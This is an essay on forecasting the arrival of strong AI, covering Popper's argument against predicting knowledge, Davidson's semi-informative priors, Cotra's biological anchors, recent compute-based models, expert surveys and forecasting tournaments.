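Even a model that is easy to compute can be wrong. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used computer simulations to conclude that if growth continued unchanged, population and industry would decline suddenly within a century. The simulations ran without difficulty, but critics objected to their assumptions about resources and technology. A model of when strong AI will arrive would also include some numbers that no data can determine.

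Kinney himself relies on the kind of opinion he distrusts, since he admits that the only evidence he has presented for P ≠ NP is expert testimony and survey data. Nobody has a data-supported model that gives the probability that P ≠ NP, yet it is reasonable to be fairly confident of it. If expert opinion can support a credence about P and NP, it can support one about AI, though perhaps a weaker one. Kinney instead concludes that longtermists should fund work on P versus NP, because a fast method for NP-hard problems could greatly improve forecasting.

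### Popper and the growth of knowledge

Popper's argument would apply even to a forecaster with unlimited computing power. He published it in 1957 in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against theories, such as Karl Marx's, that claim to have found the laws of history. The main steps are these:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
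3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no science of history that makes predictions as physics does.

Popper thought the second step was convincing in itself, because people cannot know today what they will only find out tomorrow. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 and not a future discovery.

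Popper accepted that this was not a logical proof. He gave one in *The Open Universe* (1982), where he argued that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. According to Masrani, Popper credited the method of proof to a personal communication from Turing in about 1950.

In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács explains the idea with a box that has a red bulb and a blue bulb. A superintelligent machine knows every law of physics and exactly how the box works. It must predict which bulb will be on at noon and register its prediction by pressing a red or a blue button at 11:59. A simple circuit in the box detects which button the machine has pressed and lights the other bulb. The machine's prediction is therefore always wrong, even though someone outside the story could perfectly predict everything in it.

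The program D in the proof about the halting problem uses the same trick, since it gets a prediction of its own behavior and then does the opposite. Takács agrees with the philosopher Victor Gijsbers that the two arguments have the same structure. Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers disagree. They say that the paradox arises only because the predictor has to reveal its answer to a device that will do the opposite, and that the predictor could be right if it kept the answer secret.

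Takács replies that a predictor cannot keep a prediction secret from itself. Suppose that Peter's brain is deterministic, and that a computer with complete data about it shows him its prediction of his next decision. Reading the prediction changes his brain, so the prediction no longer describes it. The computer could calculate again, but reading the new result would change his brain again.

This rules out a predictor that is guaranteed to be right about itself, but some such predictions can still come true. Peter may read that he will order tea and then order it. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed Popper's book for the London Review of Books, accepted a qualified version of the conclusion, that no calculator can predict its own future "with certainty". A probability of 30% or 70% is not a certain prediction. If the machine in front of the box could give each bulb an even chance,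 there would be no definite prediction for the circuit to contradict.

Societies react to forecasts less reliably than the circuit does. A widely believed forecast of strong AI by 2035 might attract investment that speeds its arrival, or prompt laws that delay it. Such reactions make forecasting harder, but they do not guarantee that a forecast will be wrong.

### Laws, trends and the dispute with Daniel

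Masrani uses Popper's argument against longtermists who try to predict humanity's long-term future. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had objected to an earlier essay in the same series. He pointed out that astronomers and climate scientists make successful long-range predictions, and asked whether longtermists need any other kind.

Daniel also argued that if Popper's proof is correct, it must use "predict" in a technical sense that has little to do with planning. Climate policy for the year 2100 depends on future batteries, future governments and how people adapt to heat, all of which Popper would have called unpredictable, yet nobody concludes that governments should do nothing. In Daniel's view, forecasting AI is harder than forecasting the climate but is the same kind of problem. Climate forecasters ask what will happen if emissions continue, and AI forecasters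 can ask when a computer as powerful as a brain would become affordable if prices kept falling.

Masrani answers that predicting the climate and predicting AI differ in kind, because climate science relies on laws of nature and AI forecasting relies on trends. Laws hold everywhere and always, which is why astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return in 2061, but a trend can stop at any time. A child who is one foot tall after a year and two feet tall after two years will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. Masrani thinks forecasts based on the falling price of computing also wrongly assume that a trend will continue.

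Popper drew this distinction himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he thought most scientific predictions are conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Scientists can make an unconditional prediction, such as the date of an eclipse, only when they also know that the conditions will be met. Over long periods this requires a system that is isolated, stable and repetitive, like the solar system, and human society has none of these properties.

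Masrani is right that AI has no equivalent of the law of gravity. AI models have improved regularly with more data and computing power, but that pattern could end. Daniel still has the better argument on this point, because climate forecasts also depend on trends. Scientists can use physics to estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but not how much coal India will burn in 2070. They therefore make separate projections for different levels of emissions, which is the sort of conditional prediction that Popper allowed. AI forecasters can do the same, though with much less physics to rely on.

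According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper accepted that observing trends can have practical value and insisted only that a trend needs an explanation. A forecaster who knows why computing has become cheaper can look for signs that the causes are weakening.

Masrani also cites Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting and sees no evidence that anyone can predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and a few lucky hits. This is a stronger reason for caution than Popper's proof because it is based on the results of real forecasts. Unlike a proof, it would be overturned by better results.

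### What a discovery will be, and when

Popper's second step is most convincing when applied to the content of discoveries. Masrani quotes an example from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre in which someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. Asked what a wheel is, the speaker describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that the prediction can't come true because they have just invented it.

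A forecaster can predict what an invention will do without knowing how it will work. Someone in the Stone Age, for example, could have predicted that within ten years somebody would find a way to move a heavy load without dragging it. Strong AI is defined by a list of abilities, so a forecaster can similarly give odds on when a machine will have them without knowing how to build it.

One of Masrani's critics made the related point that, before tossing a coin, a person can say there is a 50% chance that in a minute they will know it landed heads. Masrani replied that this predicts only that they will have some knowledge, not what it will be. Another reader observed that the person would be sure of knowing the result whatever the odds were, so the 50% must be about the result itself.

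The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026 is a better example than a coin, because it was a discovery. In 2025, anyone could have given odds that a proof would appear by the end of 2026, even though nobody could have described the proof without already having it. A computer can check a formal proof, so it would have been clear whether the prediction came true. AI Impacts found that about half of notable conjectures were still open after 100 years. At a constant rate, an open conjecture would have about a 7% chance of being solved in any ten years, which could serve as a starting point for the odds.

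That figure would have been a very poor guide to 2026, when AI systems solved dozens of famous problems within weeks. The rate came from a period when only people could do such work, and it changed once AI systems could do it too. Popper saw this danger in trends. It is a reason to ask what a trend depends on, but it doesn't make every forecast worthless. Gowers, for example, expected in 2000 that computers would transform pure mathematics within the century, though he could not have described any of the new proofs.

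Masrani goes much further than Popper's argument allows by calling the prediction "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" completely nonsensical. The essay also mocks the idea that the language model GPT-3 was a step closer to superintelligence than GPT-2. Later models settled open problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. This doesn't prove that strong AI will arrive within 50 years, but it is the kind of evidence that should change how likely a person thinks that is. The prediction is therefore meaningful, since nothing could count as evidence for or against a nonsensical statement.

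Popper's argument would also count against some confident sceptics. When van Rooij and Guest say that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI, they are predicting what people will fail to discover over billions of years. A law that forbids strong AI, as the laws of thermodynamics forbid a perpetual motion machine, could in principle justify that prediction, but the Ingenia theorem isn't such a law.

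## Turning possibility into a date with priors and compute estimates

Popper's argument allows people to give odds on when a machine will have human abilities, but neither it nor the theorems determine what those odds should be. To put a probability on a date, forecasters have added premises about what one may assume when little is known, how long other technologies took, and how much computing a brain does.

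### Does ignorance justify a range?

In an essay from about 2010, the physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, took three events from the science fiction author Vernor Vinge:

- A: within 100 years, people build computers of at least human intelligence.
- B: those computers quickly make themselves far more intelligent than people.
- C: this changes the world beyond recognition, which Vinge called the Singularity.

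C can happen only if B does, and B only if A does, so

P(C) = P(C|B) × P(B|A) × P(A)

Nielsen thinks a reasonable person could choose any value from 0.1 to 0.9 for P(A) and for P(B|A), and from 0.2 to 0.9 for P(C|B). Multiplying these gives a probability of the Singularity between 0.2% and about 73%. Only P(A) concerns strong AI. He would find it hard to take anyone seriously who put it at 0.01, since that would require "deep insight into how human thought works", which nobody has. He also rejects 0.99, because there may be an unknown bottleneck and because civilisation might suffer a major setback within the century.

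His main evidence is that people are overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. Someone would also have to be more than 98% sure of an argument against strong AI to lower a probability of 0.6 to 0.01.

But ignorance can't justify giving every statement a probability of at least 0.1. If we divide the century into twenty periods of five years and give each a 0.1 probability of being the one in which strong AI first arrives, the probabilities add up to 2, when they can't exceed 1. One of Nielsen's readers raised a similar problem about the steps. Splitting the last step in two, and giving each half a range of 0.2 to 0.9, would change the range for the whole step to 0.04 to 0.81. Nielsen replied that the equation is an identity, so an extra step changes nothing. That is true if the probabilities are already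 consistent, but then the ranges must depend on how the steps are divided, and ignorance alone is no reason to prefer one division over another.

A low probability also doesn't always require deep insight. Someone who knows how many lottery tickets there are can give one ticket a one in ten million chance without knowing how the balls will move. Similarly, someone might doubt that strong AI will arrive soon just because ambitious projects usually take a long time. Nielsen's range is a sensible warning against extreme confidence about a whole century, but it doesn't help estimate the probability for a single decade.

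### A rule for counting failures

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson looked for such guidance in the record of other technologies. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on the risks of AI. It defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asks the reader to imagine going into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learning each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet.

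The starting point is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. Davidson generalises it. Assume that every year of research has the same unknown chance, q, of producing AGI. A forecaster can spread their belief over the possible values of q, from 0 to 1, with a curve proportional to

(1 − q)^(1/p − 2)

The average value of q under this curve is p, so p is the probability of success in the first year. If p is 1/2, the exponent is zero and the curve is flat, as Laplace assumed. If p is small, the curve is concentrated on small values of q.

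A year of failure has probability 1 − q, so n failures multiply the curve by (1 − q)ⁿ. This adds n to the exponent, and the average value of q, which is the chance of success next year, becomes

1 / (1/p + n)

The chance of failing m more times in a row is a product of m fractions, in which almost everything cancels:

(1/p + n − 1)/(1/p + n) × (1/p + n)/(1/p + n + 1) × … = (1/p + n − 1)/(1/p + n + m − 1)

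Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success within m years:

m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036, the date Davidson focuses on.

| First-year probability p | Calculation | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 16/81 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 16/179 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 16/379 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 16/1079 | 1.5% |

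Laplace's value gives an absurd forecast for 1956, with a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The forecast also depends on the unit of time. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year chance to 99%. Davidson avoids this by choosing p to fit a longer period, such as a 10% chance in the first 20 years, so a shorter unit has a smaller p.

The 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, or from 1/1000 to 1/1064. Someone who gives AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 therefore can't justify that mainly by the failures so far. They must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

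### Choosing the inputs

Davidson estimates p from four groups of comparable achievements. The most relevant, in his view, is technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. Eleven such successes took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that never succeeded, so he allows for a much lower rate and suggests a conservative p of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. Inventions that transformed work and society are so rare that they suggest a p below 1/130. A third comparison limits p to below 1/100, because a higher value would, by the same reasoning, predict too many revolutionary technologies in the next decade. Finally, mathematicians have solved notable conjectures at a rate of about one in 170 per year, which Davidson considers the least informative comparison. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and calls all four arguments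 fairly weak.

The starting date matters mainly when p is high. With p at 1/100, counting from 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the estimate from 8.9% to 12%. Counting from 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always wanted to automate their work, reduces it to 0.22%. If ancient years are instead weighted by economic growth, because a year in the Bronze Age produced far less technical progress than a year does now, the estimate is 4%.

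The definition of an attempt matters more. Davidson also tries two alternatives to calendar years, counting an attempt as each 1% increase in the total work AI researchers have ever done, or as each 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. Both were growing unusually fast, so each year contains more attempts. The number of AI papers, for example, grew by about 11% a year, compared with about 4% for American research effort in general.

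| What counts as an attempt | Low p | Central p | High p | High p, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's final estimate is a weighted mixture of such rules. It gives AGI a probability of about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give 1% to 18% by 2036.

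The arguments about whether strong AI is possible affect this mixture only through the starting weight of 10% on the hypothesis that AGI is impossible. In the simplest version, which uses calendar years and a p of 1/300, that weight lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.7%. A 50% weight lowers it to 1.9%. A reader persuaded to raise the weight from 10% to 50% would therefore cut the forecast by about half, while choosing 1/1000 instead of 1/100 for p divides the forecast by six.

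### What the rule ignores

A reader of the summary *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that AGI has no clear-cut "first trial", and that it makes no sense to give one a probability. Davidson replied that the trials are one way to generate a curve for the total effort AGI might need, and that a forecaster can judge the curve directly without believing in the trials. He also tested a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Its probabilities were much lower than the simple rule's for the early decades, but within a factor of two after a few decades.

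A greater weakness, which Davidson acknowledges, is that the rule ignores how close researchers seem to be to AGI. If no AI has met his definition by the end of 2026, the rule counts six more years as failures, and with a p of 1/300 the probability of AGI by 2036 falls to 10/379, or 2.6%. In those six years, AI systems went from writing plausible paragraphs to solving problems that had been open for decades and helping Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis.

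Davidson intended his figure as a prior, to be updated with other evidence. Someone who thinks the progress since 2020 was 20 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't should raise the 2.6% to about 35%. A factor of five would raise it to about 12%. The rule is a reasonable starting point, but the answer now depends mostly on that factor, and the record of past technologies provides little evidence about it.

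### The brain as a yardstick

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how far away "transformative AI" was by asking when somebody would be able to afford the computation needed to train it. She defined transformative AI as AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. This is not the same as strong AI, though a machine that could do most human work would probably qualify as transformative.

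The unit of computation is the FLOP, one basic arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $4.6 million. To guess how many FLOP transformative AI would take, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that a certain amount of computation is enough. It is hard to decide what counts as training a brain, so she used six answers, or "biological anchors". Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists the median requirement for each, assuming the methods of 2020, and the weight that Cotra gave it.

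| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain does in growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from feedback over seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The network has as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes from minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
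| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes from days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six figures are far too low.

The lifetime anchor shows how much adjustment goes into these numbers. A common estimate is that matching the brain takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The first thirty years of life last about 10⁹ seconds, so matching the brain over that period takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. At GPT-3's price, that much computation would have cost about $15 million in 2020. Cotra thought this was far too low and raised the median ten-thousandfold, partly because engineered things are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

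For evolution, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals with neurons were alive at any time, and that the average one had the brainpower of a nematode worm. A total of 10⁴¹ FLOP over 600 million years (2 × 10¹⁶ seconds) is about 5,000 operations per second for each animal. This anchor is meant to overestimate the compute needed, since it assumes that engineers would search as blindly as evolution did.

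The other half of the forecast concerns what people can afford. Effective compute is the product of three things:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

Cotra expected spending to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She expected computing to halve in price about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Together these give growth of about 2.5 times a year. If C(Y) is the effective compute available in year Y, and Rᵢ is the requirement under anchor i, which has weight wᵢ, then

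P(affordable by Y) = Σ wᵢ P(Rᵢ ≤ C(Y))

The estimated probability was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median year was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### Theory, measurement and judgement

Very little in either forecast comes from the theory of computation.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The formula for updating on failures | Theorem of probability |
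| A machine could do what a brain does | Theory, resting on a conjecture about physics |
| No AGI by 2020; GPT-3's training compute; past prices of computing | Observation and measurement |
| More compute and data improve a network's predictions at a regular rate | Measured pattern that no theorem guarantees |
| FLOP per second of a brain | Biological measurements combined with judgement; estimates differ by orders of magnitude |
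| Future prices, spending and algorithms | Measured trends extended by judgement |
| First-year probability; weights of the anchors; length of the feedback horizon | Judgement |

The inputs in the last row strongly affect the answer. The feedback horizon, which Cotra called her largest source of uncertainty, could range from one second to about 30 years. Moving from the short to the long horizon multiplies the computation required by 100,000.

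The most important premise is that a network with enough computation will learn what a brain can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), described this premise as "assumed rather than demonstrated". Van Rooij and colleagues, or Landgrebe and Smith, would reject it. Cotra's forecast doesn't address their objections, but six years of steady improvement from larger networks is evidence in her favour.

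### What went wrong with the anchors

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median forecast earlier, to about 2040, partly because she now believed that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, even before it could do everything else.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, traces the error mainly to one input. Cotra forecast that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 per year in the early 2020s, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. She was close on spending and the price of computing, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and their efficiency tripled each year.

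Differences in growth rates compound quickly. Over five years, growth of 3.6 times a year multiplies effective compute by about 600, while growth of 10.7 times a year multiplies it by about 140,000. Gaining ten orders of magnitude takes 18 years at the lower rate and less than ten at the higher one. In 2025 the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's 2023 model, a later one of the same type, and its date for AGI moved from 2043 to about 2030.

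Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on one study of image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 network fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. Later work showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 network had become an easy task. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

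The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted all the anchors and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, as the aeroplane did with forecasts about balloons. He argued that Cotra's date was therefore too late, because if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. He was right that the date was too late, but Astral Codex Ten replies that no such approach had appeared by early 2026, and that progress had come from more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed.

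The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the forecast looked complicated but depended on one or two inputs, chiefly the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He was right that it depended on so few inputs but wrong about which one mattered most, since the large error was in the assumptions about algorithms. The biological details mattered much less. According to Astral Codex Ten, removing every anchor except the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

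Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised how Cotra's forecast treated uncertainty. Cotra gave a range of values for the computation required, but single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. If she had used ranges for those too, the forecast would have given more probability to early dates, and it would have been easier to see which input was critical.

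One reader of Cotra's draft compared it to a climate model and thought every discussion of AI timelines should start from it. Its adjustable inputs help show where people disagree, since someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can enter a higher requirement and a slower trend. But when the same reader entered inputs he found more plausible, he got a median near 2030, twenty years before Cotra's. The framework allows both dates, so the evidence for either has to come from the inputs.

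### Compute-based models in 2026

Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on computing power now mostly give central dates in the 2030s, and about 2030 when they use recent growth rates. The computation used to train leading AI models has grown four- to sixfold per year since 2010.

The most detailed current forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo. Its model still projects effective compute, but it defines its target by what AI systems can do, without reference to brains. The main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

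In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project compared three ways of placing the finishing line. One extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, but nobody knows what length would correspond to an Automated Coder. Another extends the revenue of the leading AI company. The forecasters' favourite uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In its simplest form, it assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

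log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

This gives a date in the spring of 2028, but current uplift is hard to measure. A study by the research organisation METR suggested a figure as low as 1.04, although METR thought its method biased the result downwards. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives about 44 months, which means early 2030. Making the starting quantity 25 times smaller delays the date by only two years because the calculation assumes that growth continues at the same rate. If growth slowed, the date could be much later.

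All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. But the methods are not fully independent, since the same people chose the inputs for each. The forecasters admit they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. They also say it is increasingly doubtful that a single quantity of training compute determines what a model can do.

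In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually everything that year. By March, in a post there titled *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she found her January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

An Automated Coder is not strong AI, and the AI Futures Project forecasts AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks as a separate, later milestone. Its dates also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. On that assumption, its model gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, lowers this to 60% to allow for mistakes in the model. An ordinary probability also has to account for the chance that governments or companies slow things down. If that chance is 30%, and a slowdown would cut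 the 60% to 20% (both figures are guesses about politics), the result is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48.

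## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Forecasts based on priors or computing power include many guessed numbers. Surveys ask people directly when strong AI will arrive. Tournaments also reward accurate forecasts, which is difficult when nobody will know the right answer for decades.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. The table shows the median answers.

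| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| People at two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

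Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while the largest group came from the AGI conferences. People who choose to work on AGI probably think it is closer than their colleagues do, and they were also the most likely to reply. Their median date for the 50% mark was ten years earlier than that of the most cited authors. The medians also leave out anyone who answered "never", as 28 people did for the 90% mark. Counting those answers as later than any date would move the 90% median past 2075.

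No such machine had been built by the end of 2022, but this doesn't show that the respondents were wrong, since events with a 10% chance usually don't happen. Their accuracy will be hard to judge until about 2040.

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a broader group, contacting everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of these 1,634 researchers, 352 replied. The survey also asked about a harder target, unaided machines that can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents gave this a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. The team's 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents, who gave it a 50% chance by 2047. According to Sarma and colleagues, that was 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before.

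### Two dates for nearly the same thing

Both surveys also asked some respondents about the "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the average forecast gave this a 50% chance within 122 years. In 2023 it gave a 50% chance by 2116, about 70 years later than the date for machines that can do every task.

The two dates should be almost the same, because an occupation consists of tasks. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines, but respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption". The earlier questions may explain more of the gap. Before giving a date for full automation, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Someone thinking of a job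 that is especially hard to automate may well choose a later date. People who think only about "tasks" may also forget how much else a job involves. The surveys can't show which answer is better considered, so anyone who quotes 2047 alone is relying on one choice of wording.

Sarma and colleagues report that changing how a survey frames the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. Different audiences also give very different answers. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, organisers asked when machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 voters, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and 41% said never.

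### Ninety-five old predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked at predictions that individuals had published since 1950. Their database had 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the author gave a range, and the year when the probability reached 50% if the author gave probabilities.

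They used the data to test two popular theories. One is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so they rejected that theory. The other is that people always predict AI is about 20 years away. The data gave this some support, since about a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead.

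Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made the same kinds of predictions, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each author arrived at a date, in which one of the entries was "expert authority". Some people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore counted as experts for one prediction and non-experts for another. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the author's field.

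| Author | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the data are sparse. AGI researchers were the most optimistic, as they were in Müller and Bostrom's poll. But the table doesn't show which group is more accurate, so the corrected study isn't a reason to trust experts or to ignore them.

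Always predicting AI in 20 years is less foolish than it sounds, and the same reasoning applies to Fortnow's joke about always giving P versus NP another 50 years. If AI had had a 50% chance of arriving in each 20-year period since 1950, the chance of it not arriving in the first three would have been 1 in 8, which is unlikely but not absurd.

Armstrong and Sotala also had a general reason to expect poor forecasts, and the spreadsheet error doesn't affect it. Psychologists have found that experts do best at tasks that repeat and give quick feedback. Predicting when strong AI will arrive has neither feature. Armstrong and Sotala add that people are much better at estimating how long routine work will take than at predicting a new insight. Their example of an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The age of the problem suggested that a proof was probably not imminent, and Alpöge and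 Claude proved the hypothesis 14 years later.

### A tournament for specialists and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tested whether debate would bring forecasters' predictions closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events over a few months or years. The other 80 were specialists in dangers to humanity, including 32 in AI.

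The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, and then discussed them in teams made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters. Next, specialists and superforecasters worked in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's arguments and could revise its forecasts. The organisers offered rewards for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

Most of the questions in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) were about catastrophes rather than strong AI itself, but they raise the same difficulty. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

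If both sides had shared all their evidence and reasoned well, their views should have ended up closer. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support of this, they found that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried others were.

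There are also more ordinary explanations. The two sides had been working for months by the time they met, and some participants later said they had run out of energy. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. The specialists were also not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

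Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. When the organisers asked members of the public about extinction, the answers were about a million times lower if the question asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages. Wording probably affects experienced forecasters less, but nobody has measured how much less.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

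A tournament can't yet pay forecasters for accuracy on questions about 2100, because the outcomes aren't known. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing good forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea in terms of a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it. If everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, each person's best choice is an honest estimate.

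However, other answers could work too. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any research. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always researches her answers carefully, they also have to do the research to match her.

The method can be described with a formula. Let θ be the true value, f one person's forecast and g the average of the others' forecasts. Suppose that this person wants to minimise

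α(f − θ)² + π(f − g)²

where α measures how much they care about the truth and π is the size of the prize. Their best forecast is a weighted average of what they expect θ and g to be:

f = (α E[θ] + π E[g]) / (α + π)

If everyone's evidence is right on average, a person's best guess about g is also their best guess about θ, so they report it honestly.

Suppose that everyone's evidence is too high by the same amount, b, and nobody knows it. Each person's guesses about θ and g still agree, so they still report what they believe. The average of many such forecasts approaches θ + b. The groups agree with each other as closely as they would if b were zero, and the organiser pays the same prizes.

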